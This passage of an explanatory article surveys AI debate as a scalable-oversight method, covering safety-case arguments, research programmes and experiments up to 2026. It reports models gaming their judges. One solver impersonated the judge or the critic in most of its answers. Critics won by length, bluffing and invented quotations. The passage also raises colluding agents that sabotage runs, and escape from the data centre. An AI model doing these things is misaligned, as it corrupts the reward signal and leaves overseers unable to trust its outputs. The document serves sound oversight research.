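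The runs must also be independent. An agent that tampered with the reset could spread its sabotage over many runs, and copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. A paper can also mislead without containing anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not control everything else a debater conveys to the judge.

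Claims 3 and 4 both fail in a high-stakes setting, where a handful of errors could be catastrophic. Retraining would come too late, and a model that had behaved well in training might behave differently when it had a real opportunity to do harm. Holding debates over candidate actions before the system takes any would be a partial remedy. Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous systems will probably not fit the low-stakes assumption, but they hope that earlier systems, under careful conditions, could do the research needed to make later ones safe. They write that "the argument in this sketch is not strong with current techniques". In the corrected paper of July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still write that it has "a lot more holes to fill".

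### An objection from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in March 2026, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York object to how AI researchers use safety cases in general. In established industries, a safety case covers a system from the first design decisions until it goes out of use. The three argue that AI researchers concentrate instead on whether a finished model is safe to release. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests before release are only one part of the argument for their safety.

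Feakins and colleagues do not discuss the debate sketch, and their objection only partly applies to it. The sketch is largely about how to train the system, including after release, but it starts from a model that has already gone through its initial training. It also mentions two other threats, malicious code and escape from the data centre, without working through either. Safety engineering would require a developer to identify the hazards at the outset, record what it did about each one and justify accepting the remaining risk.

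Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for their effect on how developers reason, and would prefer a focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that in safety engineering, a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

### The two research programmes

In a review of its work in 2023 and early 2024, Google DeepMind's safety team named scalable oversight, which it calls "amplified oversight", as one of its three main bets. The other two were research into the inner workings of models and tests for dangerous capabilities. The team said the 2023 debate theorem was not quite what it wanted, because the honest debater's work still grows with the length of the full human-checkable argument. It was already working on this problem, and prover-estimator debate followed in 2025. The team also warned that even perfect oversight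 might not be enough, because a model can behave differently in situations unlike those in its training.

DeepMind researchers returned to the question of training in August 2026 with *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe their results as "a positive update on the feasibility of debate". In early runs, however, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which swayed the judge, until the researchers limited the number of words. Claim 1 has to exclude this kind of outcome, since a debater that wins by exploiting the judge is also doing well at the game.

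AISI used the sketch as a research plan. In its May 2025 agenda, the Alignment Team proposed turning each gap in a safety case into a well-defined problem that specialists in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science could work on without following the whole argument for debate. The problems included testing whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice, deliberately training models to hack exploration, and finding theorems that turn unstable computations into stable ones. The team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund for outside research. Much of this work could be useful even if debate fails. One commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to succeed but welcomed many of the subproblems.

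Irving's work at AISI had meanwhile moved away from safety cases. In *Reflections on AISI*, he estimates safety cases took up about 80% of his technical advising at first. By the end, he spent about 20% on alignment and the rest across most of AISI's research teams. He planned to stay on as an adviser after leaving in 2026.

He later founded a nonprofit called Resolution. Its founding team includes Pfau, a co-author of the sketch, and Alex Holness-Tofts, both from AISI's Alignment Team, and researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. More Alignment Team researchers have joined them. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has awarded Resolution a $160 million grant, of which $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power it needs.

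Debate is one method within one of the research areas that Resolution is considering. The other areas include learning theory, game theory and the study of what models know. Resolution plans to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, and to use experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions. It does not expect to prove that neural networks trained by debate will be safe. Resolution's founders write that debate would be useless if its equilibria were safe but real training could never reach them. They want to use learning theory and game theory to find out which equilibria training does reach.

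## How the guarantees compare with debate experiments

Most debate experiments have used much simpler rules than the protocols in the theorems. Typically, two language models exchange a few short arguments, and researchers measure whether a judge who reads them gives better answers. In 2026 several groups used debate to train models or select their answers, and one of them tried prover-estimator debate itself.

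### Experiments up to 2024

Obfuscated arguments first appeared in an experiment with human debaters that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. They arose naturally, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that debaters in some settings will tend towards them. People lack the unlimited computing power that the 2018 theorem assumes. But Barnes has since suggested, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, that her honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics. They might have won by relying more on independent lines of evidence, which make an argument more stable.

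Later researchers mostly gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, a design they call information asymmetry. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team to argue over questions about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge saw only the arguments and verified quotations from the story. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Michael reports in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy and had a better sense of when they might be wrong.

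Akbir Khan and colleagues got the same result in 2024 with language models as debaters, and judges also became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Debate training depends on this link between winning and truth. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a Llama model by having it debate itself and found the same pattern for debate but not for consultancy. But a well-chosen quotation can settle a question about a story, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate helps less when the judge can see the text, so some of the benefit probably came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments.

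DeepMind researchers, including Zachary Kenton and Brown-Cohen, tested debate in 2024 with and without text hidden from the judge, using weaker models to judge stronger ones. According to the review by Google DeepMind's safety team, their results were less encouraging. With hidden text, debate worked significantly worse than showing the judge the text, although theory suggests it should come close. Without hidden text, judges who read a debate did no better than judges who answered alone. The experiments gave only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate. The safety team thought the debaters argued quite well and the models were poor judges.

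### Debate as a source of reward

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the solution was right. In the baseline, the solver defended its answer without a critic. The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

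The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Under a simpler prompt, the gain for one of the three was 7 points. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat its objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to support a general rule. The critic was also free to agree, and both models could win, so the experiment tested whether a judge can use a second opinion, not whether competition makes models honest.

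Arcadia Alignment, a research group, added competition by selecting winning arguments. It worked with Simon Marshall, who co-wrote the 2026 theory paper, and Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch. For each question, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It calculated how accurate the solutions would be if each side picked its most successful option from a sample. This takes more than 50,000 model calls per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

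On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge liked best raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but picking the critic's most successful critiques brought no significant gain over using ordinary ones. A better critic might be expected to help, since the theorems rely on Bob playing well. The sample was too small to detect a modest effect, and the solver may not have been under enough pressure for a stronger critic to be needed.

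Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind trained models through debate in 2026. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the final answer was right and did not change during training. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. In the baseline, the solver trained against the same judge without a critic.

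The baseline solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability matters more in practice because, on tasks with no answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and so do not know when to stop training.

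The researchers tested whether training had stabilised by matching solvers and critics from nearby stages of training against each other. Both improved early on and seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through. The matches showed no clear sign of the cycling that Piliouras and his co-authors proved for some learning rules, though comparing nearby stages could miss a slow cycle. The critic could also have learned more. When the researchers trained it on the true answers, it learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

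In another run, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied on bluffing, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. This is some evidence that extra rounds can make up for a weaker judge, though the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

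Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, which seems to conflict with Arcadia's finding that an ordinary critic is enough. The results may differ because training can discover tricks that work on the judge for every question, while Arcadia's method can only select among answers the model already gives. In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and others also trained models through debate, on easier mathematics. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

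A related method is already used for mathematical proofs. Li and colleagues cite work by Shao and others (2025) in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism, in order to assess the proof accurately. The debate theorems do not apply because the critic does not play a zero-sum game against the model that wrote the proof.

### People as judges

Language models served as judges in all of these 2026 experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also had 507 human judges. They judged claims about little-known scientific and technical subjects, and about half started with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges lacked expertise, but the debaters had no text that the judges couldn't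 see.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Judging by the percentages, the debate group had about 90 people and the single-adviser group about 80, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

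The results for model judges varied widely. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, when instructed to hold a false belief about the subject, was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. The safety case sketch uses a model in place of the human judge, but a model that matches people's opinions before a debate may still react to the debate differently than they do.

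### A test of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate. They used small models, starting with a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, and took reading-comprehension questions from the same collection as the earlier experiments. A stronger model, such as GPT-5-mini, replaced the human judge.

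The debates did not produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that training may fail to find an equilibrium even when the incentives are right, and argue that the small scale of their experiment does not fully explain the failure.

That last claim is hard to establish with models this small. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment also differed from the theorem in important ways. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the stronger model's verdicts on subclaims, whereas in the theorem it plays a zero-sum game against the prover. To represent stability, they checked the final subclaim several times and took a majority vote. This makes the judge's answer less noisy but does not change how much the main claim depends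 on each subclaim, which is what stability measures. The result is good evidence that small models do not easily learn this protocol, but weak evidence about more capable ones.

### Where the experiments depart from the theorems

The theorems describe debaters at equilibrium, but the models in the experiments by Elasky and Carro had no training in debate and followed instructions. Kenton and colleagues trained their models until progress levelled off, but did not measure how much either side could still have gained by changing strategy, the quantity that the prover-estimator theorem limits.

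Most experiments also leave out recursion. In its 2023 debate research, Anthropic used a single continuous transcript, without a tree of subclaims or an instruction to focus on one disputed point. It expected this to be less brittle, but to make some questions extremely resource-intensive or even impossible to settle. In the mathematics experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right rather than settle one small question. A faulty step doesn't prove the answer wrong, so even when a critic finds one, the judge may have to solve the problem alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

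The judge's disadvantage also differs between the theory and the experiments. In the theory, the judge could check everything given enough time, and debate saves that time. In experiments that hide a text from the judge, the judge lacks facts, which a debater can supply by quoting the text. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a weaker model used as the judge may be too bad at following arguments to give a useful signal. The gap between two current models may also be unlike the gap between people and superhuman AI.

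The oracle in the theorems gives the same answer to a given question however the debaters argue, but real judges can be persuaded. Long critiques swayed the judge in DeepMind's early runs, and invented quotations swayed it in the runs with a weakened judge. A protocol that asks the judge only one narrow question would leave less room for persuasion, but experiments with open argument cannot show how much less.

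For these reasons, an experiment's score does not refute or confirm the theorems, which only describe what happens when their conditions hold. A good score may reflect a useful quotation that a debater found, or earlier training that had already made the models better at defending the truth. Experiments can show how often the conditions hold in practice and how badly debate fails when they do not.

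### Looking for obfuscation

Irving argued in 2025 that the experiments since Barnes's had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments. Barnes agreed, and recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She would test whether they reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting small margins requires many examples, so each debate has to be cheap and shallow. The 57.6% accuracy in Carro's experiment would not meet her standard.

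The later experiments support Irving's point. An obfuscated argument has to be too large for the critic to search, but a critic can search the whole text of a short story. In a programming task, one input that produces the wrong output is enough to expose a bad solution, and Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provided almost all the benefit. Carro's debaters wrote at most 300 words each. More judges or more questions of the same kind would therefore not have made obfuscation much easier to find.

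However, if every experiment that finds no obfuscation counts as too weak, no result could show that the problem is rare. A fair test needs questions where obfuscation has been shown to work under the older rules. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, UK AISI's Alignment Project has asked researchers to build such a dataset. If false arguments on those questions kept winning under prover-estimator debate, even after a capable estimator had been trained for a long time, that would be strong evidence against the protocol as a practical method.

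Debate could also fail by rejecting too many true answers. If honest debaters often lost on questions whose answers they clearly knew, stable arguments would probably be too rare for debate to be very useful. Pfau has proposed studying this with debaters who can see a textbook's proof of a theorem and a judge who can't. The judge has to decide whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different but valid proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. It is unclear what independent evidence would look like here, so this is a hard test of whether stable arguments exist.

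### Recommended experiments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not expect experimenters to copy prover-estimator debate exactly, because training may need more flexibility. They recommend keeping its round-by-round rewards, Alice's choice of where to continue and the extra training updates for Bob, along with two other features:

- **Different roles:** Alice proposes a solution and supports it with evidence, while Bob looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. In much earlier work, the two debaters differed only in who spoke first.
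- **Stated uncertainty:** Researchers can estimate Bob's probabilities by sampling a model several times or by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. They could also have both models go through an argument step by step and compare how likely each finds every step.

The DeepMind experiment gave the solver and critic different roles and divided training roughly equally between them, but it did not use probabilities or split claims into subclaims. Guan and Hou followed the recommendations more closely, updating the estimator five times for each prover update, but used much weaker models. Kenton and colleagues plan to extend debate training to tasks without automatic checks, where oversight matters most and experimental results are hardest to judge.
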